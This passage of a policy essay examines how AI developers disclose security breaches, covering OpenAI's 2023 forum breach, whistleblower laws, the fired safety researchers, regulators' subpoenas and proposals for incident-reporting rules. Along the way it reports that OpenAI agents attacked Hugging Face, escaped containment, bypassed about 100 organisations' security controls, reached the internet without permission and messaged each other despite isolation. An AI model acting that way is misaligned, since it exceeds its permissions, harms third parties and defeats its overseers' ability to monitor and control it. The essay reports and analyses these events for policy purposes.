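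Only that last request would have covered telling a newspaper about the forum breach, and it was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that it would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He said AI companies had let employees voice worries about the technology in public because those employees kept company secrets. He preferred a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

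Achiam was right about the danger. An employee trying to expose a cover-up could publish something a competitor wants, and a company that expects leaks will tell its staff less, so OpenAI might not hold an all-hands meeting about the next breach. But the narrower right he favored would have been useless in 2023, because the breach itself was confidential. The signatories offered a partial answer by accepting that employees should go to the anonymous process first, once one existed. A regulator or independent body could then have judged whether the public needed to know.

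### Telling the government or telling a reporter

An OpenAI employee who called the FBI about the breach in April 2023 would probably already have had legal protection. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. Courts have applied it to reports of crimes by people other than the employer, and hacking is a crime. Federal trade secret law also protects someone who reveals a trade secret to a government official in confidence to report a suspected crime. There is no sign that any employee called the FBI.

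SB 53 adds only narrow protection for whistleblowers. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who heard about a breach at a staff meeting might not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The theft of some design discussions would rarely give an employee reasonable cause to believe either.

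The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, fits the forum breach much better. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability". The bill defines this as "any failure or lapse in security" that could let somebody acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise, so a lapse can qualify even if nobody has stolen anything.

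OpenAI could still dispute whether the bill covers the forum breach. The bill requires the technology at risk to be an "artificial system", meaning something like software, and the hacker reportedly took only descriptions of the technology. But an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the lapse could expose the technology itself, for instance through code or passwords in staff messages. The bill also covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to national security, and an employee might argue that OpenAI's decision not to call the FBI was such a failure. The bill would probably (perhaps an 80% chance) have protected someone who reported the breach to the FBI or Congress.

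| Protection | Whom the employee can tell | Would it cover a report of the 2023 breach? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Government agencies and managers | Probably, because the hacker committed a crime |
| SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with authority to act | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | Probably |
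| The June 2024 letter, if companies adopted it | The board, regulators and an independent organisation, then the public if these fail | Yes |

None of the three laws covers disclosures to journalists, so none would have protected the people who told the Times about the breach. They had to rely on staying anonymous. A whistleblower law can help news of a breach reach the government, but the government may also keep it secret.

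The bill might have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, because his memo, as he describes it, warned of the kind of weakness the bill covers. But he sent the memo to board members, and the bill protects internal reports only if they go to supervisors or to others "working for the employer" with authority to act. Lawyers could disagree about whether an outside director works for the company.

An employee who won a case under the bill would get their job back, double their lost pay and compensation, including legal costs. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they wouldn't need to prove the company had broken the law. No employment contract could waive these rights. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the bill could still leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models, as well as employees who report violations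 of state AI laws. The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, more than a year after its introduction, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

By 2 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

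The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, one of the two groups it had brought in to study the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and the company gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers say in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

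Duball adds in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of the three had been OpenAI's point of contact with the outside reviewers. A company spokesperson told reporters that the employees had mishandled information "outside established company procedures".

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a company rule by sharing something they believe is harmless and necessary for their job. Whether OpenAI overreacted depends on what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share, and the company hasn't said. Outsiders had much the same problem judging Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024.

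Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they will probably make other employees more guarded with outside reviewers. In their letter, the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI talked about their departure had already discouraged open disagreement. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists private research groups among those an employee can safely tell.

### What investigators can demand

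Government investigators can order a company to hand over documents without waiting for an employee to take that risk, and a court can enforce the order.

State attorneys general were the first to act after the Hugging Face attack. In a letter of 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material and warned that a court could penalise it if it did not. They also demanded that nobody at OpenAI be punished for whistleblowing. As their legal basis, they cited possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) then ordered OpenAI to produce documents under the state's law against deceptive trade practices.

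California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his investigation in September and announced a subpoena at the start of October, seeking details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. He probably issued it under California's Government Code, which lets him demand documents and testimony before suing. Bonta said developers are legally responsible for ensuring that their models don't carry out or enable cyberattacks. He can investigate whether OpenAI met that responsibility without showing that it failed to file a report under SB 53.

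The FTC sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, Axios reported (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*; see also CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi's source said each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (cited in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). The agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its planned share sale to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

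As in 2023, the FTC was using its power under the FTC Act to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It was interested in marketing materials because a company that advertised strong security while knowing it was weak may have deceived its customers. The law is a less natural fit for a theft like the one in 2023, in which no customer is known to have lost anything. The FTC would probably have to show that OpenAI had misled people about its security.

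Investigators may also learn a lot without telling the public. What OpenAI told the FTC in 2023 is still secret, and much of what the public knows about the 2026 demands comes from an anonymous source.

Investigators also don't usually ask about incidents they have no reason to suspect. The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve material about any earlier intrusion by its own models, but their list doesn't include intrusions by outsiders into OpenAI. The FTC's broader request for documents about security incidents might cover such an intrusion, depending on its exact wording.

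OpenAI revealed more while the investigations were under way. On 30 September it said it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations because its models had bypassed their security controls, may have made their services less available, or had otherwise affected them. Bonta announced the subpoena a day later, and Duball reports both developments. Pressure from the investigations may have contributed to the disclosure, but OpenAI was already reviewing its models' behaviour and might have sent the notices anyway.

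### What Congress asked

Five senators wrote to OpenAI in July 2024, less than three weeks after the forum breach became public, but didn't ask why the company had kept the breach from the public and the FBI, or whether it would do so again. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), cited the Times article. Its twelve numbered questions included whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity and how OpenAI would prevent foreign adversaries from stealing its models or research.

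OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July. He said that employees had ways to raise concerns and that the company wouldn't enforce its non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) does not mention any explanation of the breach in his reply.

That August, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many employees had requested its permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and asked for the records of each request. A full answer would have shown whether anyone had asked to tell the FBI about the forum breach.

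After the Hugging Face attack, 29 House members sent a much longer list of questions, published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026). They asked when OpenAI had learned of the incident and what rules governed when it told victims, the police or other developers. They also asked how often its models had exceeded their permissions in the past year, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. To answer that last question, a company would have to count all such events, however well it had described one famous case.

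OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline. Two days later, Representative Greg Casar called the response insufficient. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) wrote that OpenAI had mostly pointed to already published material. He wrote that the company had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, named any law enforcement or government agency it had informed, or addressed reports that earlier tests had involved disconnected monitoring systems.

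The letters had no legal force. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but individual members can't, and the House members who signed were Democrats, then in the minority. They could publish a list of the questions OpenAI hadn't answered, so reporters and investigators at least knew where to look.

Members of Congress also depend on insiders for some of their questions. In September, Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. He was following up on an OpenAI employee's remark to Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

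### What the outside reviewers agreed not to judge

OpenAI referred Casar to sources including the review by METR and Redwood Research. Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The reviewers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

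They had agreed to answer seven questions, all about the models and the test. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or how well the company investigated the incident and planned to prevent another. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. They therefore did not examine the message boards that agents had used since May, or the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

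The excluded questions matter more for disclosure than the excluded dates. The warning signs of 27 June and 5 July fell within the agreed period, but the reviewers could not judge whether OpenAI's staff had been right to let testing continue. They also could not check OpenAI's account of when it realised its models had attacked Hugging Face, and that account is the main evidence that OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but hadn't really discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

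OpenAI had some reasonable grounds for these limits. Three people could not have audited the whole company in six days, and OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. It also invited the reviewers back twice to give them more data. But a company facing investigations by attorneys general has a strong legal reason not to let outsiders put its mistakes in writing. Other companies would probably insist on similar limits after a serious incident, so voluntary reviews are unlikely to settle whether executives should have spoken sooner.

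OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers wrote that, apart from cuts noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they admitted that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had so much control over it and could refuse access next time. This goes too far, because much of the report embarrasses OpenAI. The investigation's terms were also somewhat better than those of an earlier review, in which METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its assessment of tests on another model. But the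 commenter was right that reviewers who need an invitation have a reason to be tactful.

METR wants more access than it had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the group wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. The reviewers couldn't run the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

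Other researchers, who had no agreement with OpenAI, soon found some of what the review had left out. According to Blumenthal's letter, they discovered nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website. The researchers believed OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off its agents' access. They could find the posts because the website, unlike OpenAI's staff forum, was public.

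## What should AI developers have to disclose, to whom and how soon?

The most basic argument for a legal duty to report breaches is that a theft from an AI company can hurt people who had no say in its security. If somebody stole a leading model and used it to shut down hospitals' computers, the developer might lose some business, but patients would suffer most of the harm. Left alone, a company will spend enough on security and warnings to protect its own interests, which may be much less than the public needs.

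The argument applies more strongly to model weights than to algorithmic secrets. When a competitor learns an unpublished training method, the company that invented it usually loses the most, and customers may benefit from the extra competition. The method endangers other people only if it helps a hostile government or a reckless developer build a dangerous model sooner. Few single ideas would do that, so a law that treated every leaked idea as a public danger would be hard to justify.

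Publicity can also help attackers. If OpenAI had announced in April 2023 that a stranger had read its staff forum, other hackers would have learned that the forum was worth attacking and could be breached. That risk is a reason to delay a public announcement, but not to keep the news from the FBI, and most of it ends once the company has repaired the fault. OpenAI says it did repair the fault, so fear of copycats could have justified weeks or months of public silence, but hardly more than a year.

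### Who could use a report?

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, while the private sector lacks national security expertise. A confidential report would bring the two kinds of expertise together and let the FBI check a company's guess about who the intruder was.

The agency would also need a plan for responding to the theft of model weights. According to *AI Security Priorities*, existing incident-response frameworks largely don't cover model theft, and nobody has set out a clear way to detect it, identify who did it or repair the damage. The agenda recommends exercises that simulate a theft and standard instructions for each organisation involved.

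There are few frontier developers, so a low reporting threshold probably wouldn't overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. If 20 companies each filed a report every week, the agency would receive about 1,000 a year, which a small team could read. Too many reports is a common objection to low thresholds, and a serious one for laws that cover every business in a state. For frontier developers, the greater burden would probably fall on the companies' security staff, who would have to write reports when they should be dealing with intruders.

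Other developers could also use a warning, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The report itself might leak secrets. In January 2024 hackers got into a system where chemical plants filed information about their security. The system belonged to CISA, the federal agency that would receive reports under CIRCIA. But a useful report doesn't need to include the stolen material. OpenAI could have described how the hacker got in, which addresses he connected from and what kind of discussion he read, without explaining any training method.

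### Companies hide their worst attacks

There is good evidence that companies keep quiet about serious attacks when they can. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) studied attacks on listed companies from 2010 to 2015. It separated the attacks that companies disclosed from those they knew about but withheld until an outsider found out, and used the fall in share price to estimate the damage.

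A company's shares fell by an average of 0.3% over three days and 0.72% over a month when it disclosed an attack immediately, compared with 1.5% and 3.56% when an outsider exposed an attack the company had withheld.

Some of the larger fall in share prices could reflect investors' anger at the concealment rather than damage from the attack. However, the withheld attacks also scored as more severe on an index based on the type of data, the number of stolen records and the source of the breach, rather than on share prices.

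Amir and colleagues estimated that managers disclose an attack when there is about a 40% chance that investors already believe it has happened. The exact figure depends on a simplified model of how managers decide, but the pattern fits OpenAI well. The company explained the ChatGPT bug, which users had already noticed, but not the forum breach, which no outsider is known to have suspected.

The study is a limited guide to AI companies, partly because OpenAI had no public share price in 2023. The sample also leaves out attacks that never came to light, and outsiders may be more likely to discover large attacks, which would make withheld attacks look worse than they usually are. But an AI company that loses algorithmic secrets has an even better chance of keeping the loss quiet, because a stolen training method doesn't lead to a strange charge on somebody's bill, as a stolen card number often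 does.

Clear disclosure rules seem to improve managers' behaviour. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it where state law clearly required them to report it. Where reporting depended more on their discretion, they tended to trade on the withheld information. A law that makes reporting depend on whether a theft "demonstrably" increases the risk of catastrophe gives executives far more discretion than one that makes it depend on whether somebody copied the weights.

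### Do breach-notification laws work?

American states adopted breach-notification laws in different years between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare identity theft between states that already had a law and states that didn't.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. It used half-yearly counts of complaints to the FTC from each state from 2002 to 2009, and allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. Breaches caused at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known source, so the 6.1% reduction would lower the total of such thefts by only about 2%.

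An earlier version of the paper by Romanosky and colleagues, which put the effect at 5.7%, describes two ways the laws could help. Warned customers can close accounts or freeze their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending warnings.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) studied particular provisions of these laws over about twenty years. He used synthetic control, comparing states that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states.

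| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell affected people | Down about 3–5% |
| Right for victims to sue | Down about 3–5% |
| Duty to tell a state regulator | Down about 10% |
| Duty that also covers encrypted data | Down about 10% |
| Duty to report even low-risk breaches | Up about 5% |

The last result is the best evidence that a threshold can be too low. People who get too many letters may stop reading them, including important ones. Alternatively, the extra letters may simply have prompted more people to file complaints with the FTC. Either way, the problem comes from notifying the public, and an agency with paid staff should handle frequent notices better.

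Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), however, found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states adopted the laws, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* That is a weak test, because the laws also bring previously hidden breaches into the statistics, as Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out. But Greenwood and Vaaler also found no long-term fall in the misuse of data after breaches, which is harder to explain away. The laws probably still reduce identity theft a little (perhaps a 65% chance).

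Embarrassment also may not discipline companies much. In September 2014 the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that hackers had stolen card details from Home Depot, an American chain of hardware stores. The company estimated that they took 56 million card numbers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined purchases made with one bank's debit cards at 302 of the stores over 20 weeks. It compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that didn't, since angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby.

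They found no sign that customers switched. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 10%, but the visits estimate makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits and repair costs, but not about losing customers.

Much of this evidence doesn't apply to stolen AI secrets. The most plausible way notification laws help is by letting victims protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and a stolen training method can't be protected that way. Kesari's result about regulators applies better, because an agency can investigate either kind of theft, although state regulators have far more experience with stolen customer data.

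So the studies give modest support to confidential notification, and very little to the idea that publicity would make AI companies more secure. The better reason for public disclosure is that voters and lawmakers need to know how well these companies protect what they have when deciding how to regulate them.

### Would penalties stop companies from looking?

Probably the best objection to a reporting duty is that it gives companies a reason to look less carefully for breaches, since they must report any they find and may be penalized as a result. Arnold and Llerena see a related problem with voluntary reporting, because companies that offer information receive more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face attack will not have encouraged others to report. The company faces official investigations and, according to Duball (2026) in *White House, major AI developers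 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, a class-action lawsuit under California's computer-crime law.

Aviation has the best-known answer to this problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

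In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and NASA started a confidential reporting system. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, then warn the industry about hazards. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must separately report accidents to federal investigators immediately.

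The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so its promise of protection evidently persuades people to come forward. It is much less clear how many lives the system has saved, because although flying has become far safer since 1976, aircraft, radar and training have also improved.

Like United, OpenAI in 2023 warned its own staff but not others who may have faced the same risk. But disclosure carries different risks in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide who filed a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, whereas readers could probably guess which of a few frontier developers had lost its training code. Hackers might also read safety bulletins and change their methods, which isn't a concern with physical hazards such as mountains.

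The aviation system's incentives for reporting are the part most worth copying. A law could bar agencies from using a prompt, honest report as evidence for a fine, while heavily penalizing concealment. It would also need to require basic monitoring and record-keeping, or companies could avoid reporting by choosing not to look for incidents. Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for companies' risk assessments for much the same reason.

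### What should trigger a report?

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. These could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and safety or security failures. They think the law can cover a wide range of events because the reports would be short, and an agency could adjust the list as people learn which events matter.

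This would cover far more than current state laws do, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Executives who believed their hacker was harmless might sincerely conclude that nobody had learned anything about risk from the breach. For thefts, a list of protected assets would work better: model weights, the code for training models, and unpublished research restricted to certain employees. But the theft from OpenAI's forum might not have counted if the company hadn't formally restricted the material, so the law would need to cover research the company treats as a trade secret, even if it was poorly guarded.

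Researchers have proposed several other triggers:

- *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition that includes near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't. This would help with warning signs like those at OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It fits the theft of secrets less well, because any harm may come years later and through somebody else's model.
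- *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would make developers prepare a "national security case" before they release a frontier system. They would then notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help change their security procedures. This gives the agency a job to do after it receives a report, but a duty built around released systems could easily miss a theft of research.
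- *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) deals with security incidents in which an AI agent has been compromised. Such agents matter for theft too, since an intruder who takes over an employee's coding agent may be able to read whatever the agent can.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has concentrated on how to structure a reporting system. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) studied reporting systems in other fields and recommended combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from citizens. In a follow-up, CSET proposed a standard template for mandatory reports, starting with the type of incident. A template would make it possible to compare cases, which is difficult when the law requires little more than a date and a plain statement.

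What a disclosure must contain matters as much as what triggers it. Arnold and Llerena want OpenAI to answer questions about the Hugging Face attack, including how it detected the breach, how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how quickly it alerted those affected. OpenAI has never publicly answered these questions about the forum breach. Arnold and Llerena would also give agencies power to investigate, since officials often can't know what to ask until after an incident.

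### How soon, and in what order?

How soon a developer should disclose a breach depends on whom it is telling. Police may lose evidence if they are told late, because hosting companies often delete their records after a few weeks. Other developers need a warning as soon as the breached developer knows how the intruder got in. The public can usually wait until the breached developer has fixed the fault.

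Arnold and Llerena would reserve short deadlines for a few severe incidents and allow more time for the rest. If a full report would interfere with the repair, the company could send a simple notice first and the details later. Theft of model weights clearly warrants a short deadline. Seventy-two hours, the limit in several existing laws, seems reasonable for a notice limited to what the company knows so far.

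The deadline for telling the public is more debatable. It needs to be fixed, because a company or an agency can always find a reason to wait longer. A deadline of six months after discovery would leave time for repairs and for most of an investigation, and a judge could extend it if the police showed that they needed more. The notice could be one paragraph that gives the date, the kind of information stolen and whom the company told.

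### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, becoming the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly in its request. Constantin quotes the company as wanting to cover conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This describes what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face but not a hacker stealing from OpenAI, so the change would not have exposed the 2023 breach. In the reported wording, OpenAI also asked for monitoring rather than public disclosure of the findings.

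Some people suspect that OpenAI wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, said the costs could create a "moat" around established companies, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. His company sells AI control systems, so he might profit from such rules, and his warning about the costs went against his own interest, if anything.

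OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier in a letter to Governor Newsom, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot". It now says that stricter security for its own training and testing has taken a lot of engineering work and computing power and has delayed its research.

The suspicion that such rules favor large companies is reasonable for monitoring. Watching thousands of agents during training takes staff and computers, which cost a start-up proportionally more. The objection is much weaker for reporting a theft, because a short notice costs very little and SB 53's computing threshold excludes nearly all small developers. A legislature worried about favoring large companies could require every frontier developer to report thefts, but require the expensive monitoring only from those above the law's revenue threshold.

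### The White House accord and the Paris Call

The two main agreements of autumn 2026 rely on promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review reports on their controls.

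Duball's summary of the accord mentions no duty to report incidents to the government or the public, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

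An auditor might make a breach harder to hide, but one who reports to a board committee would probably change little unless they also had a duty to tell someone outside the company. OpenAI's board knew about the forum breach in 2023 and did not tell the public.

The Paris Call, signed on 9 November, recognises the value of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among companies, among governments, and between the two (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The listed signatories include nine governments, among them France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, xAI and the United States are not on the list.

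*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks teeth. The complaint is fair, because the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and the text sets no deadline for reporting. However, the agreement's wording is broad enough to cover a theft from a developer, unlike that of OpenAI's request to California.

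OpenAI may also be developing its own rules for disclosure. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), a paper on how penalties can encourage concealment, cites a TechCrunch headline of 5 September in which the company said it was "working on a framework" for more disclosure. A public promise with clear thresholds would be useful because regulators could hold the company to it. But CNAS expects voluntary sharing with the federal government to be insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency, and the pattern Amir and colleagues found suggests the same.

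### Sharing among companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model abilities.

This route is fast and reaches people who can use technical details immediately. It also avoids the danger of giving sensitive information to an agency that can't protect it. But members are competitors, and if a company admits to a breach, a rival could use the news in a sales pitch. The company will therefore be more willing to share an attacker's address than to describe what it lost. The public and companies outside the forum hear nothing.

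An intermediary could reduce the first problem by passing on warnings without naming the victim, much as NASA does with safety reports from pilots. With so few members, some would still guess which company it was, but a warning such as "check this forum software for this fault" would reveal much less than an account of the theft. Legal protection would also help. A 2015 federal law shielded companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025, which makes it a poor basis for long-term cooperation.

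### The 2023 breach under each proposal

OpenAI has not said when it discovered the forum breach, but it must have known by the all-hands meeting in April 2023. The table shows the Frontier Model Forum as it actually was, and the other proposals as if they had already been in force then.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who hears, and when | Who would have heard about the 2023 breach |
|---|---|---|---|
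| Arnold and Llerena | Model theft, loss of control, and other events that reveal risks or security failures | Government, with a short notice first if necessary | Probably a government agency, in spring 2023 |
| Center for AI Policy | Any breach or vulnerability | The public, promptly | The public, in spring 2023 |
| Dixon and Frase | AI incidents, through mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports | Depends on the detailed rules | Uncertain, though an employee might have filed a voluntary report |
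| *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* | AI incidents that bear on national security | A government agency | Probably nobody, since the executives saw no such threat |
| OpenAI's request on SB 53 | Models that could break into other organisations | No recipient in the reported wording | Nobody |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | Auditors and a board committee | Perhaps the auditors, besides the board |
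| Paris Call | Serious cyber and AI control incidents | Governments and other companies, with no deadline | Perhaps a government, at no particular time |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities | Member companies | Nobody in April 2023, because the forum didn't exist yet |

The Center for AI Policy's proposal would have informed the public earliest, but it set no threshold or deadline. Read literally, it would also make companies announce weaknesses before fixing them. Arnold and Llerena's approach avoids that danger but lets the government decide whether to tell the public at all.

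If OpenAI had been required to give confidential notice within 72 hours and public notice after six months, the FBI would have heard about the breach by early May 2023 at the latest. Other developers could have received a warning about the forum's weakness that month, if it affected them. The public would have known by the end of October 2023, more than eight months before the Times article.

An early report would have given the FBI fresh evidence, though agents might still not have caught the hacker, since police never identify many of the people who break into computers. It would also have given White House officials a chance to learn about the theft before they accepted the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which barely covered algorithmic secrets.
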